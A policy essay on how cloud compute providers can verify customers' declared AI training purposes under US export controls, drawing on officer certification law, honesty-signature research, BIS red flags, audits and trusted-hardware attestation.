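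None of the studies discussed here gives an accuracy for telling a recommender from a language model. All seventeen AI models that Gargiulo and Kulp tested were language models. Rahman and Tajdari built their program to detect training of any kind, and the workloads in their paper's main text include image classifiers, speech recognition and language models, but no recommenders. The facility meter detects a regular cycle, so it would presumably respond to a recommender trained in synchronised steps just as it does to a language model.

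The closest result that Rahman and Tajdari cite comes from WAVE, a system Xu and colleagues described in 2026. It sorted inference workloads by model family with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, using detailed counters inside the chip. Reading these counters added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time. An eight-week job would take two years at the lower figure, so a provider could at most sample short stretches of a customer's work. WAVE also analyzed models that were already trained, so its accuracy may not carry over to training.

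A data center that relies on the recommender exemption today would therefore have to get most of its evidence elsewhere. For example, it could ask the customer to show that it runs a large shopping site and has a team working on recommendations.

### Why a general-purpose model has no single purpose

For some models, knowing the model type and the training data rules out most purposes. A model trained only on weather measurements can predict the weather, which may interest an air force as well as farmers, but it cannot write software.

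During the main part of its training, a general-purpose language model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text and computer code. The developer's business plan, however clear, need not affect this computation. A company that wants to sell a legal assistant and a ministry that wants to analyse intercepted messages could start with the same code and nearly the same data. Even a provider with complete access to the run might not be able to tell which customer it had.

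Developers determine much of a model's purpose after the original training run, and doing so can take little computation. The Lisbon company's 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of specialised examples, might use 100 million tokens and would then take 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original run. At the same 40 percent utilisation, 32 H100s could do it in under an hour. These chips have about 4 percent of the computing power at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply.

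A new owner could do this fine-tuning in another country. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes. If the company published the weights instead, anyone with an internet connection could adapt them, and its list of recipients would no longer be a reliable guide to who has them.

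Resale can change the purpose during a rental. The Lisbon company might lose its main client in the fourth week and sell the remaining time to another firm. The bill and the hardware would stay the same, and if that firm used the hardware for something forbidden, that alone would not show that the Lisbon company lied at the start.

For general-purpose models, it therefore helps to ask about present facts as well as plans. The company may not know what its model will be used for in two years, but it should know who is paying for the run, whether it has promised the weights to anyone and who may log in to the machines. There are usually contracts, invoices or account records that would support or contradict these answers. A promise about future recipients can still be useful because it obliges the customer to report changes, but it is not evidence of what the recipients will do.

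### How much a declaration changes the odds

A calculation illustrates how much a provider learns from the declaration itself. The inputs are hypothetical, since nobody knows the real figures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 customers have a prohibited purpose. Of the other 980, 99 percent declare an acceptable purpose, while the rest refuse to answer or fill in the form badly. Of the 20, 95 percent also declare an acceptable purpose, because they are willing to lie and know what to write.

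Suppose the provider then checks each acceptable declaration, and the check catches 40 percent of the false ones and wrongly flags 3 percent of the true ones.

| Group of customers | Prohibited purpose | No prohibited purpose | Share with a prohibited purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |
| No acceptable declaration | 1 | 9.8 | 9.3% |
| Acceptable declaration | 19 | 970.2 | 1.9% |
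| Acceptable declaration, passes the check | 11.4 | 941.1 | 1.2% |
| Acceptable declaration, flagged by the check | 7.6 | 29.1 | 20.7% |

Before the check, an acceptable declaration lowers the risk only from 2.0 to 1.9 percent, because honest and dishonest customers give almost the same answer. The chance of an acceptable declaration is 0.95 for a dishonest customer and 0.99 for an honest one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, therefore multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 0.95 divided by 0.99, or about 0.96. A refusal is more informative, but only about 11 customers refuse, and most of them are honest.

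The check changes the odds far more. A false declaration is about 13 times (40/3) as likely to be flagged as a true one. The risk rises to about 21 percent among flagged customers and falls to 1.2 percent among those who pass. The provider can begin by investigating 37 customers instead of all 1,000, and expect to find between seven and eight of the 20.

A declared purpose is useful mainly because measurements of the workload can contradict it. Training a language model on 2,000 chips in Osaka is ordinary, so a measurement showing it would not be suspicious on its own. But if the customer had declared that the chips were for inference only, the same measurement would contradict that declaration.

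The check's usefulness therefore depends on how specific the declaration is. Suppose the form lets customers write "AI research", and the check now catches only 5 percent of false declarations while still flagging 3 percent of true ones. About 3 percent of flagged customers would have made false declarations, barely more than among customers in general. If a customer is lying, a declaration that gives a model size, a client, a start date and a named recipient creates more chances for a contradiction. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses automatic checks built into AI hardware, similarly argues that a complicated false claim may be hard to keep consistent across several sources of data, even if none of them is conclusive.

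The accuracies from the classification studies measure how well a program recognises training, which is different from what the 40 percent in the example measures. Lying only about who will receive the model doesn't change the power draw, so the provider would need evidence from outside the machines, such as ownership records or payments, to catch that lie.

The results also depend heavily on how rare prohibited purposes are. If only 2 customers in 1,000 had one, the same check would flag about 30 customers, and on average fewer than one of them would have a prohibited purpose. Reducing false alarms helps a lot whether prohibited purposes are rare or more common. If 20 of the 1,000 customers had one and the false-alarm rate were 1 percent, 44 percent of flagged customers would have a prohibited purpose.

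Even in the original example, about four out of five flagged customers are honest, so a flag justifies asking questions but is a poor reason to cancel a contract. An honest customer may be reluctant to reveal its code to prove its innocence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the customer could instead reproduce the false alarm with a different, harmless program. This would show that the check can wrongly flag legitimate work, although a dishonest customer might be able to do the same.

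## What an officer's signature adds

Someone at the customer company usually knows who will receive a trained model, even though this can't be determined from the data center's machines. The person who signs the declaration may not know, but requiring a senior officer to sign gives the company a reason to find out what its staff know before it replies.

American chip rules have not gone this far. BIS's May 2025 list accepts a signer of any rank. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January rule, lists what exporters must certify and does not mention the signer's rank. The best evidence on officers' signatures comes from company accounts, where the United States has required them since 2002.

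### Why the signer's rank could matter

Suppose the Lisbon company's sales manager, who arranged the resale to the robotics laboratory, fills in the provider's form. The manager may not know that the laboratory has promised the model to a ministry, and has little reason to ask, because the answer could cost them their commission.

If the provider requires the chief executive's signature, someone with authority over the whole company becomes answerable for the form. General laws against false statements may apply to any signer, but a chief executive usually has more to lose than a sales manager.

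The chief executive probably doesn't know the answers and will have to ask. A cautious one will want written assurances, known as sub-certifications, from the head of engineering about what the cluster will run and from the finance director about who is paying. An employee who would otherwise have kept quiet about the ministry must then disclose it or lie in writing.

When an officer signs, the company also can't claim that a sales manager acted alone and nobody senior knew. If the chief executive certifies the answers "after reasonable inquiry", investigators can ask for the records of that inquiry. An executive who made no inquiry has signed a false statement, regardless of how the customer used the chips.

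| Signer | What the signer probably knows | Power to get answers | Likely defence if the form is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales or purchasing contact | The order and the price | Little | A junior employee made a mistake |
| Authorized signatory | The contract | Can ask, but may be unable to insist | The signatory relied on colleagues |
| Chief executive | Strategy and main clients, but rarely individual training runs | Can order any employee to answer | Subordinates deceived the chief executive |

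An authorized signatory is someone the company allows to sign contracts on its behalf, often a lawyer or a purchasing director. Their signature makes the company's promises enforceable, but it is weak evidence that anyone checked the facts.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the former chief executives of Enron and WorldCom claimed ignorance of huge accounting frauds at their companies. Two sections of the act require a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign certifications that accompany its financial reports.

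Under section 302, both officers certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue statement. They also vouch for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep the numbers accurate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, enforces this section through civil proceedings. Justia's *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) summarises an appeals court's ruling that the SEC can sue officers who certify false statements as well as those who fail to certify at all.

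Section 906 carries the criminal penalties. Under it, officers certify that the report fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. An officer who certifies a report knowing that this is untrue faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is willful, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

Carelessness can violate section 302 but is not a crime under section 906. The lawyer Cydney Posner, in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, describes an SEC complaint alleging that a chief executive signed both a filing and its certification without reading either. A law journal comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002*, argues for criminalising recklessness as well.

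### The HealthSouth case

The first criminal charge for false certification concerned HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company that had been inflating its profits since 1996. Its chief financial officer, Weston Smith, had known about the fraud for years. According to the newspaper report *Law on CEO Awareness on Trial With HealthSouth's Scrushy* (2005), a colleague testified that within a week of the act's passage Smith told him he "just couldn't sign" and was quitting. Smith signed after co-workers pressured him.

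The report that HealthSouth's former chief financial officer certified on 14 August 2002 overstated the company's cash by more than $300 million and its total assets by about $1.5 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003). He went to the authorities nearly seven months later and was the first HealthSouth executive to report the fraud, according to his testimony as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Exec Calls HealthSouth Hot Line a Joke*. He had gone along with the fraud for years, and the new signature requirement frightened him, but he still signed.

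Prosecutors also charged the founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with false certification. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five former finance chiefs, and several testified that Scrushy had ordered them to falsify the numbers. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and prosecutors produced no documents tying him to the fraud. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2005.

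One acquittal is weak evidence about section 906 in particular. Scrushy faced about three dozen counts, and lawyers quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* thought the jurors would probably have convicted him of false certification too if they had believed he knew of the fraud. Even with the signing requirement, prosecutors still had to prove what he knew.

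Smith, whose cooperation had helped to expose the fraud, went to prison. JURIST's *HealthSouth whistle-blower sentenced to 27 months in prison, $1.5 million fine* (2005) called his sentence the harshest in the case up to then. His punishment might discourage an engineer from reporting a false compute declaration after signing a sub-certification for it.

Sub-certifications became common after 2002. The head of a trade group for finance officials estimated in 2005 that about 90 percent of public companies required the heads of business units to sign them, and said that management knew where to look when someone refused. Sub-certifications also protect the executive at the top. As the lawyer Dave Lynn explains in *One More Anniversary* (2022), it is harder to prove that an executive knowingly certified a false report if subordinates had assured the executive in writing that it was correct.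 More specific assurances give the executive a better defence.

For a compute declaration, this trade may still be worthwhile. If the Lisbon company's sales manager falsely assures the chief executive in writing that there is no resale, the chief executive may escape blame, but investigators have a document showing who lied. This works only if the company keeps the document, so a certification form could require the signer to keep all sub-certifications for several years.

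### How often officers face consequences

Kate Plourd (2007) reported that a federal task force on corporate fraud had obtained 1,236 convictions in its first five years, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 chief financial officers. Only three of the chief financial officers were convicted of directly violating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but a new securities-fraud offence created by the act played a role in more than 50 cases.

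Prosecutors have won some certification cases at trial. The Department of Justice's *Securities Fraud Related to Biodiesel Fraud Scheme Convicted in Jury Trial* describes the conviction of Jeffrey Wilson, the chief executive of Imperial Petroleum, for falsely certifying reports, securities fraud and other crimes. His company had told investors that its Indiana plant made biodiesel, when the plant was buying finished fuel and passing it off as its own. A due diligence team that inspected the plant foiled a further fraud worth $25 million.

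Civil enforcement has also been limited. *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), by law professor Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, counts fewer than two dozen SEC actions from 2020 to 2024 alleging false certification by chief executives or finance chiefs. The SEC filed 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 alone. It has never brought a case solely over a negligent certification, and has apparently brought only one solely over a knowingly false certification. Most of the officers it pursued ran small companies.

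These counts leave out officers whom the law deterred, because an officer who refuses to sign a false report generates no case. They show that authorities mostly treat false certification as an extra charge in a fraud case. A compute customer might make a false declaration without committing that kind of fraud, since it may pay its bills and cause no investor to lose money. Prosecutors would then have to rely on the false statement itself or on a breach of export controls.

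### Whether certification improved financial reports

In June 2002, just before the act passed, the SEC created a natural experiment by ordering the top two officers of 947 large companies to certify the companies' recent accounts under oath. The deadline for 688 of these companies was 14 August. If investors learned something new from the signed certifications, share prices should have moved when these arrived. Researchers measured this with "abnormal returns", the difference between a share's actual return and the return predicted from its usual relationship with the market.

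*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* found no significant reaction among the 688 companies, whether or not they certified. More than 95 percent certified on time, and the rest were already publicly known to be bankrupt or to have accounting problems. HealthSouth's false certification is dated the day of the deadline, so the requirement did not expose its fraud, which was still secret.

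Other researchers got different results. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies that certified. Beverly Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 40 banking groups and estimated gains of 0.85 to 1 percent. The gains were statistically significant only for groups that certified at least five days early, perhaps because the first signatures reassured investors about the other groups. Hirtle argues that a signature would be more informative for banks because their accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to assess. Compute customers are also hard to assess from outside, but rising share prices are evidence that investors trusted the accounts more, not that the accounts were accurate.

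India's Companies Act of 2013 made certification mandatory for annual accounts but not for quarterly ones. Shette and Kuntluru (2025), in *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, checked the profits of 4,128 companies for signs of rounding up in the two years before and after the change. A manager who turns a profit of 19.8 million rupees into 20.1 million changes the second digit from nine to zero. Benford's law, which describes how often digits occur in many kinds of natural data, predicts that about 12 percent of second digits will be zeros and 8.5 percent nines. Before the change, the second digits of annual profits deviated significantly from this pattern. Afterwards they did not, while quarterly profits showed no improvement.

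The contrast with quarterly profits makes certification a plausible cause. But the same law changed other parts of company governance that could have affected annual accounts, and rounding up is mild manipulation compared with inventing $300 million in cash.

Honest companies may also be more willing to sign. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to inflate their earnings. Signing may have made them more careful, or careful companies may have been more likely to volunteer. If the second explanation is right, a voluntary signature helps a compute provider identify careful customers, but a mandatory one is less informative because everyone who wants the chips will sign.

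Cunningham (2025) told a congressional committee that restatements, in which companies correct their past accounts, surged after the act, declined and then surged again, and concluded that the act had not materially reduced errors. But stricter controls can also expose old errors, so the number of restatements is a poor measure of how many false reports companies file. The studies suggest that officer certification makes honest mistakes and small manipulations somewhat rarer, but none shows that it stops a management team that has decided to lie.

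### Whether signing makes people more honest

A signature might also make people more honest by reminding them of their duty to tell the truth. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people lied less if they signed a promise of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. In their first experiment, 101 students solved puzzles, reported their own scores on a mock tax form and earned money based on those scores. A second laboratory experiment had 60 participants. In a third study, 13,488 car insurance customers reported their mileage, and those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles, or 10 percent more, than those who signed at the bottom. Governments tried the idea on their own forms.

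The five original researchers and two others then tested it again in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). They ran six studies with 5,794 participants and found no effect in any of them. One study directly repeated the first experiment, this time with 1,235 people. The first experiment had found that signing first reduced over-reporting by about one standard deviation, a very large effect, but in the repeat the difference was close to zero. The team also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began.

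After the insurance data was published, anonymous researchers found more serious problems with it, which they described with the research blog Data Colada in 2021. The distances were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with none higher, whereas real drivers cluster around a typical distance. The mileages that thousands of customers had supposedly written down showed no sign of rounding. Half of the baseline readings for customers' first cars were in a different font and nearly duplicated the other half. The bloggers concluded that someone had fabricated the data, though they could not tell from the file who had done it. The journal's retraction notice is dated 13 September 2021, according to a statement by one of the original researchers, Nina Mazar (2023).

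The failed replications concern where people sign, and Kristal and colleagues make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. Research on honesty oaths comes closer to that question. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a small average reduction in cheating (0.13 standard deviations), although the oath increased cheating in one of its studies. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages in a laboratory game fell from 56 to 41 percent when participants could sign an oath, but the difference was not statistically significant.

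A provider therefore has no good reason to expect much from moving the signature box or adding more solemn wording. Someone who sets up a company to obtain forbidden computing power is also very different from a student in an experiment who overstates a puzzle score for a few dollars.

### Signatures from compute customers

Officers of a public company usually have careers and property to lose, and outside auditors examine the accounts they sign. Some compute customers are companies like this, but the ones that worry governments most may not be.

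A shell company can appoint a nominee director, who lends their name to the company for a fee and follows the real owner's instructions. The nominee may know nothing about the training run and sign whatever they are given. Requiring a chief executive's signature doesn't help, because the shell can give the nominee that title too. The provider could demand the beneficial owner's signature, but it would first have to find the owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises chip sellers to check when a customer was incorporated and treats a virtual office address for an end user as a red flag. The incorporation date and address may reveal more about a shell than its director's signature does.

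Other signers are real executives who live where American courts cannot easily reach them, but the government can still act against their companies. BIS warns that it may add foreign parties to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods, for training models that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction for D:5 parties. It may do this even if they broke no export rule. The threat is serious for a robotics manufacturer that depends on American chips, but weak for a shell company that its owner can quickly replace. A provider could require a co-signature from an officer in the United States or an allied country, but the customer might appoint someone just to sign and tell that person very little.

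Even an honest officer may not know what engineers will train. Financial certifications cover a period that has ended, but a declaration made before a rental is largely a forecast. The officer can certify present facts after inquiry, but can only promise to report later changes.

The officer could sign again at the end of the rental, stating what ran, who paid and who has received the weights. This statement would be closer to a Sarbanes-Oxley certification, since the officer could check it against job logs and invoices. It would come too late to prevent a forbidden run, but a customer that had done one and wanted to rent again would have to lie a second time, in more detail, and the provider could compare the statement with the billing records.

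*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 papers, found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a whole had substantial direct costs, which fell disproportionately on smaller companies but declined over time. Personal liability may also deter good people from these jobs. When the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would ask chief executives and chief compliance officers to certify their companies' compliance programs, critics feared that fewer people would want to be compliance officers (Law360, 2022). The Law360 article argues that the benefits outweigh the risks if companies prepare these certifications rigorously.

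### Requiring the signature only for large rentals

The main argument for a threshold is that the cost of a careful certification depends only partly on the size of the rental. Suppose the internal inquiry and legal advice cost $20,000 and an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Renting 760 H100s for 90 days, roughly the computing power at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply, would cost about $3.3 million, so certification would add 0.6 percent. A university group renting eight H100s for a week would pay about $2,700, and the same certification work would cost more than seven times that.

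An officer's signature is also likely to work best for large rentals. A company that can spend millions of dollars on computing usually has contracts, a finance department and executives with something to lose, although a well-funded front company may have none of these. At a ten-person start-up, the chief executive may well be the engineer who starts the run, so requiring an officer's signature would add little to an ordinary signed form.

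A customer could avoid a threshold by splitting the work between several providers. A form could require the officer to certify the company's total rentals across all providers, so that a customer who splits an order to avoid the threshold would also have to lie. No single provider could check the total, but an investigator with access to several providers' records could. A threshold in chip-hours, unlike one based on speed, would also cover customers who rent fewer chips for longer.

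Fine-tuning is harder to cover because it needs so little computing power that any threshold low enough to include it would include nearly every customer. An officer who signs for the original training run could certify plans to hand over the weights, but not what a later owner does with them.

A threshold also selects the companies whose chief executives are furthest from the engineering. The chief executive of a large AI developer would sign relying on several layers of sub-certifications and could later blame any of them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act partly addresses this by requiring the finance chief, who is closer to the numbers, to sign as well. For a training run, the equivalent would be the executive in charge of the research team, who can find out what the cluster is running and would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

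## How providers check a declaration and when they may rely on it

A provider that holds a customer's signed declaration can still break American export law if it has good reason to think the declaration is false. Several controls on AI chips apply only when a company has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. The EAR defines knowledge to include awareness that such a use or user is highly probable. BIS can infer this awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more.

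The definition dates from 1996, according to *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The firm thinks the most important enforcement trend is that BIS now relies more on the "high probability" part. The definition doesn't specify what percentage counts as a high probability.

### How far a signed form protects the provider

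Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the EAR, a company generally has no duty to verify what a customer tells it unless it sees a red flag, in which case it must inquire. If it finds no good explanation, it should hold off on the transaction or take the matter to BIS, for example by applying for a license.

Suppose the Lisbon company has certified that only its own engineers in Portugal will use its 4,000 chips. The provider knows nothing to the contrary, so it can rely on the form. In the second week, one of the provider's support engineers receives a request from a user with an email address at a university in Chengdu. The provider now has to ask who the user is. A contract showing that the user is a freelance programmer might settle the matter, but a second signed assurance would add very little.

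One red flag does not amount to knowledge. In the earlier example with 1,000 customers, about one in five of those flagged had a prohibited purpose, which few people would call a high probability. But if the provider sees the flag and proceeds without asking, BIS can treat that as evidence that it knew. The support engineer's knowledge can also count as the company's, even if the compliance department never hears about the email.

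BIS uses the term "self-blinding" for a company arranging not to find out what customers will do with its product. Its guidance gives the example of sales staff who discourage customers from discussing their plans. A letter to the Commerce Department, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, quotes BIS's warning that self-blinding does not protect a company from liability and would be an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

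Compute providers have legitimate reasons not to look at customers' code and data, so it can be hard to tell when they are improperly avoiding information. The guidance against cutting off information applies to what reaches a company in the normal course of business. A provider that has never read its customers' code is therefore not cutting off such information, but one that tells support staff to stop recording where users work probably is. It is less clear what a provider must do with usage data that it collects for billing but never analyzes for signs of a false declaration.

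### Whether any rule makes reliance safe

The May 2025 guidance contains no safe harbor, which would protect a provider that followed prescribed steps even if the customer lied. The nearest equivalent is the general rule that a company need not verify a customer's answers when there are no red flags, and this protection ends as soon as something contradicts those answers. Morgan Lewis advises data centers that end-use statements are still necessary but may not be enough to overcome red flags.

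BIS has decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, warned exporters not to treat this decision as a "blanket safe harbor", because sales to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau still need a license.

For some controls, the provider's honest belief is no defence. Morgan Lewis explains that the ban on unlicensed exports to companies on the Entity List applies whether or not the exporter knew it was dealing with one. BIS might be lenient with an exporter deceived by a convincing false form, but the export would still be a violation. A September 2025 BIS rule would extend the ban to companies in which listed parties own at least 50 percent, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). If the suspension ends then, an exporter that is mistaken about a customer's shareholders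 could violate the ban even if there were no red flags.

The November 2026 rule also weakens the argument for relying on a form. In June, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) had complained that BIS's then-latest guidance mentioned no due-diligence requirements for chip producers. The new rule requires "robust due diligence" from data centers and exporters. The general permission to accept a customer's answers does not apply where the EAR expressly requires checks, so a data center that had only collected signatures would have a weak case for relying on them.

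BIS does let the factories that make and package chips rely on formal evidence. It presumes that certain advanced chips are subject to its strictest AI chip controls, but the factories can overcome this presumption in specified ways. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule narrowed these options for chips from designers that BIS has not approved. The presumption is about what a chip is, and a factory can establish that much more easily than a data center can establish what a tenant intends.

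A provider can also lose the ability to rely on a declaration long after the sale. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids a company to use, store, service or finance an item if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. If a data center accepts a declaration in January and learns in June that it was false, it may no longer be able to run the servers lawfully. On a related point, BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 about foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Crowell & Moring, another law firm, bona fide data center operators do not have to stop using chips they already have under that guidance until further notice.

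### The red flags of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed eleven red flags specific to AI chips. Some point to a front company: a residential address for a large order, almost no online presence, English and foreign-language websites that don't match, or an address close to that of a company on a US restricted list. Others involve a customer who lacks something an honest one should have, such as a known installation address or enough power to run the servers. BIS also tells exporters to look for small inconsistencies, such as a telephone number from a different country than the supposed end user.

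Two of the flags are almost useless by themselves because almost any young or fast-growing AI company raises one of them. One applies to a customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when BIS first restricted them, and the other to a customer whose purchases rose significantly after that date. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and demand for these chips grew everywhere. A seller would learn much more from finding that a customer's address is residential.

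The last flag on the list applies to a compute provider that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. Unlike the attestation that BIS recommends, which covers only training, this flag covers every kind of use. A provider in Malaysia that runs trained models for a company in Shanghai can therefore sign the attestation truthfully and still raise the flag, and its chip supplier then has to inquire further.

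BIS says that unwillingness to attest "may be" a red flag. The qualification is reasonable, because a customer can have legitimate reasons to refuse. Morgan Lewis notes that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. The firm suggests that each side could instead agree to share the accurate information the other needs to comply with its own laws, though it concedes that this makes the contract less certain. To protect a trade secret, a customer may also refuse to describe its training data. It has much less reason to hide where its parent company is based, and BIS lists refusal to disclose that as a separate red flag.

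### Checking the declaration item by item

Chip sellers make some of these checks on data centers, and data centers make others on the customers who rent from them.

| What the customer declares | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and owners | Date of incorporation, company registers, ownership records up to the ultimate parent | Nominee shareholders, registers that omit the real owners |
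| Line of business and ability to pay | Accounts, staff, existing products, source of payments | A well-funded front company |
| Capacity of a data center | Power supply, cooling, floor space | The same capacity shown to several sellers |
| Location of the chips | Site visits, serial numbers, independent auditors | Chips that leave after the visit |
| Size and dates of the workload | Billing and chip-usage records | Its purpose, and work done at other providers |
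| Recipient of the model | Contracts, invoices, a second declaration at the end | Private agreements |
| That nothing has changed | Renewed declarations, alerts for new users or payers | Changes that leave no record |

Ownership is the most important identity check because it often determines whether a license is needed. Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace the ultimate beneficial owners of all their customers, wherever they operate. Company registers make this easy in some countries, but in others it is nearly impossible. Official approval does not guarantee that a company is what it appears to be. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes buyers with empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned suppliers of the Chinese military.

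A provider can quickly test whether a declaration is plausible by comparing the rental bill with the customer's finances. At $2 per chip-hour, the Lisbon company's 4,000 chips cost about $10.8 million for eight weeks. If its accounts show annual sales of $3 million, the provider should ask where the money is coming from. A recent investment round would be an ordinary explanation, and bank records could confirm it. Payment by an unrelated trading company would suggest that the Lisbon company is renting for someone else. The test works poorly on start-ups because an honest, well-funded one can have few products, little revenue and large bills, much like a front company.

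A seller can check whether the buyer's building has enough power to run the chips ordered. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 5,000 chips need around 6.4 megawatts before cooling. A building with a two-megawatt supply can't run them, and the seller should suspect that they are going elsewhere. This check doesn't detect a buyer who orders too many chips by spreading the orders across several sellers. If a buyer with an 8-megawatt building orders 5,000 chips from each of three sellers, each seller's auditor can truthfully report that the building can run the order, although all three orders together would need about 19 megawatts. To catch this, somebody has to add up the orders, and competing sellers don't normally share them.

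Auditors can detect more by checking serial numbers. If 500 of 5,000 chips are missing and an auditor looks for 50 chosen at random, the chance of finding all 50 in place is about 0.9⁵⁰, or half a percent. If 50 chips are missing, the chance of finding all 50 in the sample rises to about 60 percent. The auditor must choose the sample and read the numbers directly from the chips, because a customer that picks which racks to open can hide any number of missing chips. Smugglers have also staged whole inspections.

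A chip seller or a government would have more reason to trust an auditor it appointed itself than one hired by the company being audited. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that American authorities are investigating, has hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The firm may do the work scrupulously, but its client has a strong interest in the result.

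For tenants, the provider's billing and usage records remain the best check on a workload's size and duration, as long as the provider counts the machines and hours itself rather than relying on the customer's software.

A declaration also needs renewing. A policy statement by BIS (2025) confirms that a change of use or user can count as a transfer, so a provider that hands an existing cluster to a new tenant may need to repeat the original checks. If customers file a declaration only once a year, a change in the second month could go unreported for ten months. It would be better to require a new declaration whenever the customer changes owner, another company starts paying, users log in from a new country, or the customer asks for many more chips. The provider can see the last three for itself and then compare the customer's answer with its records.

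### What trusted hardware could prove

A provider could check more of the declaration if the customer could prove facts about its code without revealing it. "Confidential computing" might make this possible. It keeps a customer's program and data encrypted in a protected part of the machine that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

The proof comes from remote attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor. When a program starts, the processor computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single line, and signs the hash with its key. Anyone can then use the manufacturer's public certificate to confirm that a genuine processor is running that exact program.

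The provider cannot learn what secret code does from its fingerprint alone. The Lisbon company and its provider would therefore need to agree on a small measuring program that both could inspect. It would run in the protected area next to the training code, record the number of parameters, the amount of data and the total operations, and send the provider only those figures. Attestation would show that the agreed program had produced them. A more ambitious version might establish that the training data consisted of shoppers' clicks, which would support a claim to the exemption for recommender systems.

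Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that customers might eventually be able to prove facts such as the type of training data they used or whether they had run a particular safety test, but that this needed more research and development. As of 2026, some of the components are on sale. Nvidia has included confidential computing in its data-center chips since the H100, and Intel and AMD offer it in their server processors. The software for measuring workloads is much less mature. It would have to interpret unfamiliar code correctly, work across thousands of chips without slowing them much, and cover every chip the customer uses. It still seems to be mainly a research proposal, so a provider could not rely on it to check a declaration today.

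The hardware is not completely secure either. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and used them to forge attestations, including for work on Nvidia chips. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a remote customer does not have, so the attack is more worrying for a customer that does not trust its provider, or for a government relying on proofs from a data center whose owner may be lying.

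Even perfect attestation would leave out the client and the recipient, because a measuring program has no access to the customer's contracts.

Nvidia has also deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said its purpose is to help detect and prevent chip smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). It could help a seller check whether chips are where the buyer said they would be, which is a different problem from establishing what a tenant is training.

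### Cadence and the customer with two names

The case of Cadence Design Systems shows what can happen when a seller's records are in order but its staff know the customer is really someone else. Cadence is a Californian company that makes software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because of its work on supercomputers that the US government linked to nuclear weapons research. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying a customer called Central South CAD Center, which was an alias for the university.

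Employees knew this. A few months after the listing, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Anyone at headquarters who compared the customer's English name with the Entity List would have found no match. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls.

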